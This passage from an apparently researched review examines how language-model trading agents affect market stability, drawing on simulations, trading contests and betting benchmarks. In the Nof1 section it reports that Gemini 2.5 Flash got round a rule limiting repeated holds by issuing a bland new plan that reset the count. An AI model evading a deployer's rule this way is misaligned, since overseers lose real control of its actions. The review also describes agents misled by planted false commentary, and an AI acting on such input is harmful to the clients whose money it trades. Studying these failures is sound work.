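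Pairs of models with higher average capability, measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), had more correlated remainders. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs, or 48% when users' ratings replaced MMLU-Pro. Sharing a provider made no significant difference with either measure, which suggests that buying models from several companies may not make agents much more independent.

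Ross and colleagues also estimated that averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, so the average correlation between models' remainders was about 0.48. Because agents running on different models are already this similar, making them identical would increase the standard deviation of their average order by only about 44%, while doubling their boldness would increase it by 100%.

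The statistics overstate how certain the link with capability is. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could influence many results, but the regressions treat the pairs as separate observations. The two measures of capability also give different rankings. GPT-5.4-nano is second from last on MMLU-Pro among the eight models for which Ross and colleagues list scores, but third by users' ratings. The most capable model on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

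In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market for one stock. Its true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. The other traders placed random orders. Ross and colleagues raised the proportion of traders that were language models in steps, using one model at a time and running each setup five times. The price followed the true value more closely as that proportion rose.

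Bolder trading helped make prices more accurate in this market. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for a given mispricing, and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 came between the two on both measures.

The effect reversed when Ross and colleagues added misleading commentary. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that believed them would value a $120 share at less than $100 and sell it at $100 when it should buy. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all the models' trades were in the right direction.

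This experiment shows that language models can all fall for the same false story, but not that similarity between the models caused the damage, because every agent read the same comments and each market contained only one kind of model. A fairer test would give several dissimilar models the same comments and then give copies of one model different comments. Ross and colleagues also ran each setup only three times and included no well-informed trader who could profit from the agents' mistakes.

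### When cautious rules cause market-wide selling

Kohli simulated a market of 20 US shares and reached a different conclusion about which kind of similarity matters. The agents follow rules instead of running on language models. Each agent's assessment of the shares combines a part common to all providers, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client. Kohli based the underlying returns on real ones from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' orders then move the simulated prices.

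Many of the agents also have safety rules. Half of them reduce their holdings when volatility rises. For example, an agent with 60% of its money in shares might aim for a portfolio volatility of 12%, which it meets when the shares' volatility is 20%. If the shares' volatility rises to 40%, the agent sells half of them. Three in ten agents halve their exposure when the account has fallen 15% from its peak.

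Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the whole market down over five days, and reported the fall exceeded only 1% of the time. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those caused by a robo-adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed accounts only once a month. Someone tracking only volatility would have missed this danger, because the market's usual volatility barely changed, from 19.5% without the agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

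Putting all the agents on one model did not increase market-wide selling. Opinions mostly lead agents to sell one share and buy another, while safety rules lead them to sell shares and hold cash. Kohli also tested boldness by letting agents bet more heavily on their opinions. This increased the typical difference between an agent's return and its standard portfolio's return from 0.8% to 3% a year. The extreme five-day fall in the market barely changed, going from 1.95% to 1.86%, but the extreme moves that agents caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%.

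The model still mattered when one provider had a fault. Kohli gave all the agents of one provider the same false bad news for five days. The market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the agents of every provider received the false news, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% regardless of how the agents were divided among providers. Using several providers therefore protects against a fault in one model, but not against false news that misleads all of them.

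The most effective remedies left agents' opinions alone and changed when they sold.

| Change | Effect on the extreme five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No clear effect |
| More personalized opinions | 3% to 6% larger |
| Large trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different safety thresholds for different agents | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, different thresholds and a cap on agents' daily trading | 63% smaller |

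The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients. Every client would still have a risk limit, but the agents would not all reach their limits on the same day.

In replays of past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper than the actual one. But the 2008 fall was about 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought again before prices reached the bottom.

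These results depend on Kohli's assumptions about how many agents use safety rules and how strongly their trades move prices. The simulation has no bargain hunters who buy when agents sell, and large-scale data on real agents' orders do not yet exist. Still, the simulation gives a reason to doubt that cautious agents always make markets safer. If companies that sell agents respond to blame by giving all their agents the same safety rule, each customer may be better protected while the market becomes more likely to fall suddenly.

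### Whether language models follow the crowd

The best evidence against the herding view comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper in which Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The traders buy or sell an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each sees a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another, and everyone can see the earlier trades.

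In one version, a trader should never follow the crowd, because the price already reflects what others know. The price starts at 50, and one purchase raises it to 70. If the next trader gets a bad signal, it cancels out the good signal behind that purchase, so the trader should value the asset at 50 and sell at 70. In another version, prices adjust more slowly, and following the crowd can be profitable.

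Across the versions, the language models followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, while people did so in about 20%. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd. Even after Hansen and Lee told them when following others would be profitable, they still tended not to.

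The models acted independently, so they sometimes ignored useful information in other traders' actions. They also shared a human bias about color. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, very few of the models' decisions were rational. Agents that never copy each other can still make the same mistake if they learned the same associations in training.

Hansen and Lee averaged their results over four models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may behave differently. Their experiment also gave each agent its own signal, so it tested imitation but not the effect of shared news, which caused large errors in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. The two studies are compatible, because a thousand agents could ignore each other and still all sell after reading the same article.

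### Bubbles in markets of language models

Results from experiments on price bubbles conflict more directly. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a market where groups of people often produce large bubbles. The models generally kept the price near the asset's true value, whether one model or several took part. Their strategies also varied less than people's, so a mistake by one could be more likely to affect the rest.

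*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) did find bubbles in a similar market with fourteen models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. At a price of 20, a share's dividends would yield only 3.5%, so buying one made sense only if another agent would later pay more for it.

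Some markets contained 20 copies of one model, and others contained 12 copies each of two models. The agents expected recent price changes to continue, and they traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. During bubbles, they often wrote that they were chasing momentum or planned to ride the bubble and sell before it burst. Prompts discouraging such habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts encouraging them made bubbles larger.

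A deployer could therefore affect a whole market by giving the same prompt to thousands of agents. But Ouyang and Sui banned borrowing and short selling, so an agent that recognized a bubble could sell only the shares it already had. Their results apply best to markets where few well-informed traders can bet against a bubble.

### Runs on a fund

Copies of the same model may also act differently. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested this with a game in which 30 of a fund's 50 investors decide whether to withdraw their money early. Each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, and the investors who stay bear that loss. For example, if withdrawing pays 1 and staying pays 1.2 when nobody withdraws, staying pays only about 0.79 when the other 29 active investors all withdraw. Each investor therefore does best by doing what the others do.

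Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error what action pays best in each situation. The Q-learners all withdrew when the fund's prospects were below a certain level and all stayed when they were above it. But if the fund could fail completely, they withdrew far too often, even when the average payoff from staying was unchanged, and their shared caution made the fund less stable. After a few total losses, they stopped staying and so never learned that it would pay on average.

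The language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, with identical prompts and settings that minimized randomness. The risk of complete failure did not make them withdraw more. But when either staying or withdrawing could be sensible, some copies stayed and some withdrew, because they reached different conclusions about what the other copies would do. When each copy received its own imprecise information about the fund, the copies agreed more closely and behaved much as economic theory predicts.

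Copies of the same model therefore won't necessarily act alike. In a summary of this research, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) called language models safer for financial stability and Q-learners more predictable. The 2025 draft of *Ex Machina* recommended that regulators test AI systems together, because an algorithm that behaves well alone may join a panic when it interacts with copies of itself.

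### Algorithms that exploit trend followers

Similar agents can also lose money to a few better-informed ones. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji of algorithms that learn by trial and error and can plan ahead. When good news arrives, the algorithms buy enough to push the price above the asset's new value. Traders who follow trends then buy too, and the algorithms sell before the price falls back. The algorithms learn to do this together without communicating.

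Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Informed algorithms buy at an average of $106 and push the price to $112. Trend followers then buy, their buying raises it to $118, and the algorithms sell to them at an average of $115. The algorithms make $9 a share, and the trend followers lose $5 a share when the price returns to $110.

The Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* explains that the underlying model produces this result only when a small number of informed traders face investors who buy when prices rise, and the traders who could correct the price have limited capital. Language-model agents might be those trend-following investors. Kohli cites research in which language models weighted recent returns about three times as heavily as people did when making forecasts, and Ouyang and Sui's agents also expected trends to continue.

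If retail agents do behave this way, they would gradually lose money to the informed algorithms. But customers might then switch to agents that don't follow trends, and the scheme would stop working. No study has tested these informed algorithms against language-model agents that users can replace.

### What central banks expect

Central banks and other supervisors have warned about similarity more than about boldness. According to Kohli, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund in 2024, and the Bank of England in April 2025, identified herding or reliance on a few AI providers as possible threats to stability. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board on the danger that institutions with similar models will behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

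Economists have proposed several reasons why AI could make a financial crisis worse. A model that Danielsson (2024) developed with Uthemann predicts faster and more severe crises, because AI systems share data, act quickly and have more reason to sell when others sell. It also implies that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well the authorities use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August, Brunnermeier (2026) worries that AI agents may understand people much better than people understand AI agents, which could make prices harder to interpret. He suggests keeping some markets separate so that people can still trade if AI-driven markets fail.

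These warnings come from theory and experiments, not from crashes that language-model agents have caused. To detect the danger early, supervisors would need to know how much agents buy and sell in total each day. Kohli tested possible warning signs in 80 simulated economies. A measure that combined agents' total orders with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later extreme falls, while the concentration of model providers explained none of it. Brokers could calculate agents' total orders without revealing any customer's trades, but no regulator collects this figure yet.

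### Similar errors outside trading

The correlation floor applies whenever many agents' errors add up, even without a market price. Ross and colleagues give the example of medical billing, where hospitals' agents might all learn to associate the same diagnostic codes with insurers' payments. Insurers' agents might in turn all learn to reject the same valid claims. A hospital that checked only its own agent might find nothing unusual, even though the errors would affect the whole health system.

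Companies that use one coding agent to review another's work face a related problem. Suppose an agent leaves a fault in 5% of its changes. If a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses misses 10% of those faults, 0.5% of changes reach users with a fault. If the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses and misses 60%, the rate is 3%, six times as high. Shared weaknesses are a real possibility, since a study of more than 350 language models, cited by Ross and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. But coding agents have nothing like the falling prices that force other traders to sell, so their similar errors would usually add up without setting off a chain reaction.

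## Whether AI agents have lasting risk dispositions

Selection on risk appetite works only if agents differ in lasting ways, and recent trials of language models give some evidence on whether they do.

### What would count as a lasting disposition

Suppose the average agent has an exposure of 2, and customers move all their money to agents that averaged 3 last year. If every agent keeps its exposure, the market's average rises to 3. If an agent that was one unit above average last year is typically 0.3 units above it this year, the average rises only to 2.3. If an agent's exposure last year doesn't predict its exposure this year, the average stays at 2. Biologists use the same calculation to predict how far a trait will shift when breeders select for it.

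Agents can have lasting risk dispositions even if they all take less risk in a crash, as long as their ranking from most to least risk-taking stays the same. The model that takes the most risk in one task would also do so in other tasks, under other prompts, in rising and falling markets, and after its developer releases a new version. Three trials in 2025 and 2026 used overlapping sets of models, so comparing their results roughly tests this.

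Short trials measure risk much better than skill. Six weeks of trading gives thirty daily returns, enough to estimate an account's volatility with a standard error of about 13% of that volatility. This can easily distinguish an agent with a volatility of 10% from one with 20%, but it provides very little evidence about which agent will earn more next year.

### Alpha Arena's first season

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the US research lab Nof1, language models trade with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, written before the first season ended, describes the rules. Six models started with $10,000 each and traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts never expire and let a trader bet with leverage on a price rising or falling. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, some technical indicators and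 the state of its own account. It replied with an order, an exit plan and a confidence score from 0 to 1. All six had the same prompt and the same goal, to maximize profit. They received no news and no record of their earlier decisions.

The season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that only two models made money, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a profit of $2,232 and DeepSeek v3.1 with $489. GPT-5 lost the most, ending with $4,126 according to the crypto news site ForkLog, a loss of 59%. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives a larger loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 38. Each of the six models made a profit on only 25% to 30% of its trades.

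Returns changed quickly. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, according to Protos. Late in the season, Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* still showed DeepSeek in first place with a gain of 46%. It finished up 5%, so a customer who had copied it at its peak in the last week would have lost at least 48% of their money. In *Zero alpha*, magnusross compared the final results with those of a simulated random trading strategy and found no sign that any model had done better than chance.

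In several trial runs before the season, Nof1 found that the models' trading habits stayed consistent from run to run, although their ranking by return did not. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but the models' confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded. Gemini traded most often and Grok 4 usually least often. Claude hardly ever bet on a falling price.

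They held under similar instructions, however, and Nof1's instructions affected how much risk the models took. In early runs, the models traded so often that fees consumed their profits. Nof1 responded by encouraging fewer and larger positions, allowing leverage, and tying position size to the model's confidence. Qwen's large positions might therefore result from its high confidence and Nof1's rule rather than a disposition to take risk. If the prompt had not tied position size to confidence, Qwen might have bet no more than GPT-5.

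Position size is also an incomplete measure of risk. Qwen set the tightest limits on its losses, while Grok and DeepSeek usually set the loosest. Suppose one agent takes a position worth ten times its capital and plans to sell after a 1% fall, and another takes a position worth three times its capital and plans to sell after a 5% fall. If both sell at their limits, the first loses 10% of its capital and the second loses 15%. But if the price fell 8% overnight, before either could sell, the first would lose 80% and the second 24%. Which agent is taking more risk depends on how likely such sudden falls are.

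### The same models in a second season

Nof1's next contest, Season 1.5, moved to US shares and lasted two weeks, ending on 3 December 2025. Eight models each traded in four modes, for 32 accounts in total. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, describes a standard mode and three variants. In "Monk", models were told to preserve capital and trade less. In "Situational Awareness", each model was shown its rank and asked to finish first. "Max Leverage" required 20x leverage on Nasdaq trades and 10x on all others. Only six of the 32 accounts made money.

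This design tests disposition better than the first season did, because it changes the instructions while keeping the models and the market the same. A model that took more risk than its rivals in both Monk and Situational Awareness would have a disposition that persists when the prompt changes. Situational Awareness also gives a model that has fallen behind the same goal as a fund manager who trails at mid-year. Max Leverage is less informative because it removes one of the main ways a model could show caution.

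The returns differed from those of the first season. A previously unannounced model, Grok 4.20, won with a gain of about 12%, according to the AI news site Aigazine. Soon after the season, Qwen3-Max's account held $5,953 and DeepSeek v3.1's held $5,940, so the only two models that had made money in the first season had each lost about 40%. GPT-5.1, the successor to the first season's worst performer, held $8,912, a loss of 11%. Qwen and DeepSeek had not been updated between the seasons, so the change in their returns must have come from luck, the new market or the new prompts.

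### The Hong Kong trial

In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school began a similar trial with ten models. Each managed $100,000 and could trade major currencies, precious metals and an S&P share index. All had the same tools, live data and leverage settings, and the researchers did not prescribe a strategy. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports the results after six weeks.

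| Model | Trades | Risk-taking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 500–800 | – | +9.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 500–800 | Careful | Among the top three |
| GPT-5.4 | – | Low exposure | Near break-even |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Over 1,000 | – | Substantial loss |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over 1,000 | High leverage | Large drawdown |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 1,000 | High leverage | −15.1% |

The models clearly differed in how much risk they took when nobody told them how much to take. GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low, which limited both its gains and its volatility. Gemini and DeepSeek used high leverage and had larger drawdowns. Taking more risk did not bring higher returns, and Kimi, which managed its risk carefully, did better than both Gemini and DeepSeek.

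Luck alone could produce the gap of 25 percentage points between first and last place. Among ten accounts with no skill, independent results and an annual volatility of 24%, the best and worst would finish six weeks about 25 points apart on average. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Qwen trades currencies better than DeepSeek, though it is decent evidence that GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini in those six weeks. HKU Business School itself warns that six weeks under one set of market conditions cannot measure long-term ability.

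### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same dispositions appear in a task without shares or currencies. Five models, each run five times, bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each agent started with the equivalent of £100,000 and was told to make it grow as fast as possible over the long run. Before each of the 120 matchdays, the agent saw the bookmakers' odds and could write programs to predict results from decades of past matches. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, of as little as a penny.

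| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Prediction error above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

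Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so an agent betting at random would lose about £5 of every £100 it staked. The best policy for an agent that could not predict matches better than the market was to bet pennies. One GPT-5.4 run worked this out midway through the season and bet pennies until the end.

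The same model's results could vary widely between runs. Gemini gained 34% in one run and lost everything in another, with the same prompt, data and matches. Grady and colleagues estimated from resampled results that Claude would make a profit in about a third of seasons. A customer who saw one of those seasons could easily mistake the profit for a sign of skill.

The last column of the table explains much of the ranking. It compares each agent's log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the actual outcome, with the market's. The models with larger errors lost more money. Grady and colleagues concluded that poor predictions were the main cause of the losses, which poor risk management often made worse.

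GPT-5.4's result also depended on caution. At fair odds, an agent that stakes the full Kelly fraction on every bet loses money at a rate equal to its excess log loss. If that excess were 0.016 per bet, the agent would typically lose about 84% of its money over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9% on average, which suggests that it usually staked far less than the Kelly fraction its own predictions implied.

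### Appetite, belief and execution

An agent may stake too much because it is risk-seeking, because it overestimates its chance of winning, or because its program fails to carry out its plan. These causes can look the same in an account's history, and they can partly cancel out.

Suppose an agent makes 120 bets that each pay even money and have a 52% chance of winning. The Kelly fraction for such a bet is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 4% of its bankroll. The agent wrongly estimates the chance of winning at 60%, which gives a Kelly fraction of 20%. Because it is cautious, it plans to stake only a quarter of that, or 5%. But a fault in its program makes it stake 10% every time.

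| Stake per bet | Reason | Typical result after 120 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Kelly fraction for the true chance | +10% |
| 20% | Kelly fraction for the mistaken belief | −77% |
| 5% | The agent's cautious plan | +9% |
| 10% | What its program stakes | −11% |

This agent has a low appetite for risk, although its 10% stakes, two and a half times the Kelly fraction, would look reckless to someone who saw nothing else. Telling it to be more careful might lead it to plan even smaller stakes, but the faulty program would ignore them.

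It is hard to judge an agent's appetite for risk without knowing its beliefs, as a trade from Alpha Arena shows. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and already held a $12,400 position in one cryptocurrency. It then bought about $67,000 of bitcoin, raising its exposure to 7.7 times its capital. It planned to sell at a gain of about $1,840 or a loss of about $1,030, and gave its confidence as 0.72.

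If that meant a 72% chance of reaching the higher price, Claude could have risked 56% of its account under Kelly's rule. It risked 10%, which is cautious. But a trade with these payoffs has to succeed 36% of the time to break even before fees, and no model made a profit on more than 30% of its trades over the season. At a 30% chance, Claude shouldn't have made the trade under Kelly's rule. The trade happened to succeed, as bitcoin reached the target less than 16 hours later.

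KellyBench has many examples of faulty execution. Nearly every model discussed Kelly stakes in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent had no sound rule for sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it when betting. Kimi wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction, but could not format the commands needed to run it. That run ended when Kimi accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its money, on one match between Burnley and Luton. The bet violated Kimi's own staking plan, so it is not evidence of extreme boldness.

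Incompetence can also look like caution. Another Kimi run placed no bets for 18 matchdays because the agent believed the season had finished. In an earlier version of the study, the model Arcee Trinity bet nothing in two of its three runs because it failed to find or use the betting tools. Grok 4.20, which won Alpha Arena's Season 1.5, declared the season over too early in two of its three runs and went bankrupt in the other.

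Grady and colleagues also scored each run against a 52-point checklist written with experts from betting funds. About 55% of the runs that scored 5 or less went bankrupt, compared with 8% of those that scored between 11 and 18. The checklist gives points for sensible stakes, which explains some of this link. Adaptation seems to matter too. Runs in which agents kept updating their predictions lost 11% on average, while those in which agents never changed their approach lost 70%. In one run, Claude cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly fraction after a series of losses. A less capable agent with the same attitude to risk might not have noticed the losses.

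The effect of selection depends on whether an agent takes risks out of appetite or incompetence. Customers who avoid Kimi because it went bankrupt may be avoiding a fault in how it uses commands, which its developer may fix in the next version. The average agent would then become safer without anyone selecting for caution. An appetite for risk could survive such improvements, and a more capable model might act on it more effectively.

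### Which habits carried over

Comparing the trials shows that some habits lasted across tasks and versions, and others did not.

| Model family | Alpha Arena, first season | Hong Kong trial | KellyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Smaller positions than Qwen, lowest confidence | Low exposure | Fewest bets, never ruined |
| Gemini | Smaller positions than Qwen, most trades | High leverage, over 1,000 trades | Most bets, sometimes ruined |
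| Claude | 38 trades | Over 1,000 trades | 202 bets, never ruined |
| Grok | Usually few trades | About 200 trades | Could not finish reliably |
| DeepSeek | Loose limits on losses | High leverage, over 1,000 trades | – |
| Kimi | – | Careful | Sometimes ruined |

OpenAI's models show the clearest lasting disposition. GPT-5 was the least confident trader in Alpha Arena, and GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low in Hong Kong and preserved its money best in KellyBench. Google's models were consistently active, but that doesn't show they consistently took large risks. Gemini's positions were small compared with Qwen's in 2025, and its leverage was high in 2026. Claude went from 38 trades in about two weeks to more than 1,000 in six weeks. Kimi was careful with currencies and lost nearly everything on football in KellyBench, though those losses had more to do with execution than appetite for risk.

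The same versions of four models took part in both the Hong Kong trial and KellyBench: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 was the most cautious of the four in both, judging by exposure in the Hong Kong trial and number of bets in KellyBench, and Gemini was probably the boldest in both. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same models would come first and last in both one time in twelve. The match is suggestive at best, particularly since the measures differ and it is easy to pick ones that agree after seeing the results.

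Cautious agents could still lose money in these trials. GPT-5 took small positions in Alpha Arena but lost the most. This may be because it often bet on falling prices, and it was still losing when the leading models' accounts peaked. A customer who judged GPT-5 only by its returns would have thought it reckless.

Rankings by return carried over less well than habits did. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test at Tsinghua University in which models traded Chinese shares over a period from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers removed identifying details so that the models could not use memorized information about each company. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85% while the market gained 37%, but Kimi, one of the best performers in Hong Kong, lost 24%. Qwen also came first in Hong Kong and in Alpha Arena's first season. But it lost 40% in Season 1.5, and those results came from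 three different versions of Qwen, so it is hard to say whether it has any lasting advantage.

Customers who choose agents by past returns could still make bold agents more common, as in the ranking of 100 agents without skill, but only to the extent that those agents keep taking more risk.

### How much depends on prompts and software

Small changes to a prompt that have nothing to do with risk can alter an agent's trades. Nof1 first listed market data from newest to oldest. Although the prompt explained the order, several models read the data in reverse and mistook rising prices for falling ones. When the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models failed to settle on an action. A model's risk appetite measured in one trading app may therefore not carry over to another that presents the same account differently.

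Other habits persisted despite instructions. In one test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing to hold its positions more than three times in a row. The model complained in its private reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time. It issued a new trading plan with a bland explanation, which reset the count, and then went back to holding without breaking the rule. Agents may get around a deployer's written risk rules in the same way, whereas a broker's limit on borrowing does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

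Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann found a similarly persistent tendency in *Biased Echoes* (2025), a study of chatbots' investment advice. The portfolios that language models recommended had extra risk from several sources, including concentration in particular countries and industries and a preference for investments that had recently performed well. Attempts to correct these biases only partly removed them. Wang and colleagues' prompts gave similarly imprecise control.

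Better instructions can improve results more than better software. Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 their experts' checklist in three further KellyBench runs. It scored 55% on the checklist, up from 29.5% in comparable runs without it, and lost only 0.7% on average. Neither giving it more than 30 research papers nor running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, helped. Three runs per version are too few to measure the size of these effects, but only the checklist told the model how to set its stakes.

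In other tests, the surrounding software mattered more. The forecasting platform Metaculus surveyed 39 developers who had entered bots in its autumn 2025 tournament. It concluded that when everyone uses a leading model, scaffolding, meaning the prompts and programs around the model, makes a much larger difference. This finding concerns accuracy, but the same could be true of risk. *When Agents Trade* (Qian et al., 2025) tested several designs of trading agent on five models in live share and cryptocurrency markets. The designs ranged from aggressive to conservative, and the choice of model made less difference to results. Some of the variation was deliberate, since the researchers had included designs with different risk styles, but it still shows that a designer can make the same model behave boldly or cautiously.

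### Models, prompts or products

Customers usually choose a product, which combines a model with instructions, software and limits. Suppose two products can each run on either of two models, and the agents have these exposures:

| | Cautious product | Bold product |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Model Y | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Model Y is bolder in both products, so it has a lasting disposition in the sense that it keeps its rank. With money spread evenly over the four combinations of model and product, the average exposure is 1.35. It would rise to 1.55 if all customers switched to Model Y, and to 2.1 if they all switched to the bold product instead. Selection between products would therefore raise average exposure nearly four times as much as selection between models.

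The effect of choosing a product may also last longer than the effect of choosing a model. When the developer replaces Model Y, the new model may be no bolder than Model X. The bold product's instructions and limits can stay in place through many such replacements, and its deployer can test each new model and adjust the instructions until customers have about the same risk exposure as before. But the deployer could also change the instructions overnight, so a product's risk disposition lasts only as long as the deployer wants it to.

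The choice of model matters most where the product leaves the model the most freedom, such as when a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account and gives it only a vague instruction. If OpenAI's models stay cautious from version to version, customers who switch to them would lower the average risk in such accounts. Ouyang and colleagues found that extra training can make a model more cautious, so developers' training methods could produce this continuity. The evidence for continuity so far comes from three short trials and a handful of versions, and developers had released stronger successors to most of these models by late 2026.

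Among coding agents, too, selection probably works more on products than on models, because a company can change an agent's permissions without changing the model. Some failures seen in KellyBench, such as declaring a task finished too early or writing a safeguard and never running it, could also happen in long coding tasks. The trading results can't show which coding model takes the most risk, since how careful Kimi appeared to be changed even between currencies and football.

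## Whether users choose the bolder agent

Customers can change the market's average risk by moving between bold and cautious products. The movement of money between investment funds is weak evidence of which kind they prefer, because riskier funds often also differ in fees, advertising and strategy. Laboratory experiments can hold those factors constant.

### An experiment on copy trading

Copy-trading platforms such as eToro rank users by their past results and let others copy their trades automatically. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reproduced the main features of these platforms in an experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg.

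Each student chose one of four assets, which started at a price of 100 and lasted for 40 periods. Students could sell at any time but could not buy again. In each period, the prices of B, C and D were equally likely to rise or fall, but C and D could also crash to 50 and stay there.

| Asset | Rise or fall each period | Chance of a crash each period | Chance of a crash within 40 periods | Average final price |
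|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| B | +5% or −4% | 0% | 0% | 122 |
| C | +5.5% or −3% | 1% | 33% | 127 |
| D | +10% or −3% | 4% | 80% | 118 |

D is much more likely to crash than C and is worth less on average at the end, so only someone who likes risk for its own sake should choose it. Few of the students seemed to like risk in this way. Before trading began, they chose among four coin-flip gambles, each designed to appeal to the same people as one of the assets. Only three of the 176 students picked the gamble that matched D, yet 38 chose D in the first round of trading.

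In the second round, 80 students faced the same choice with no new information. Another 48 first saw a list of what those 80 had earned in the first round, ranked from highest to lowest, with the asset each had chosen. The remaining 48 saw the same list and could press a button to copy anyone on it. A copier earned whatever the copied student earned in the second round, without knowing which asset that student would hold.

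| What students saw | Number of students | Chose D in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 80 | 32.5% |
| The ranking | 48 | 48% |
| The ranking and a copy button | 48 | 65% |

The 65% includes students who copied someone who had chosen D in the first round. Among students who had a copy button but made their own choice, 52% chose D, close to the figure for the ranking alone. The ranking therefore seems to have raised the share choosing D by about 15 percentage points, and the copy button by another 17.

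Students who had seen the ranking also kept D longer, selling it after about 21 periods on average, compared with 11 for students who saw nothing new. D has a 58% chance of crashing within 21 periods and a 36% chance within 11.

But the groups already differed before anyone saw a ranking. In the first round, 15% of the students in the no-information group chose D, compared with 27% in the other two groups combined. In the second round, the share choosing D rose by 17.5 points in the no-information group and by 29 points, to 56%, in the other two. By this measure, the ranking and the button together added about 12 points, half of the 24-point gap in the second round. Chance could explain the early difference, but the effect of seeing others' success is probably smaller than that gap.

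### Who copied whom

Seventeen of the 48 students with a copy button used it. Of those 17, 12 copied the top earner, 15 copied someone from the top five, and 15 copied someone who had chosen D.

Cautious students were the most likely to copy, even though copying led them to take more risk. Apesteguia and colleagues estimated that students who chose a gamble one step safer at the start were about 33 percentage points more likely to copy, although the link was only weakly significant after controlling for other traits.

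The layout of the list may have contributed. It showed five students at a time, and 29% of participants with a copy button never looked past the first five, so they didn't see how badly D had turned out for others. Among participants who saw only the ranking, 4% never looked past the first five.

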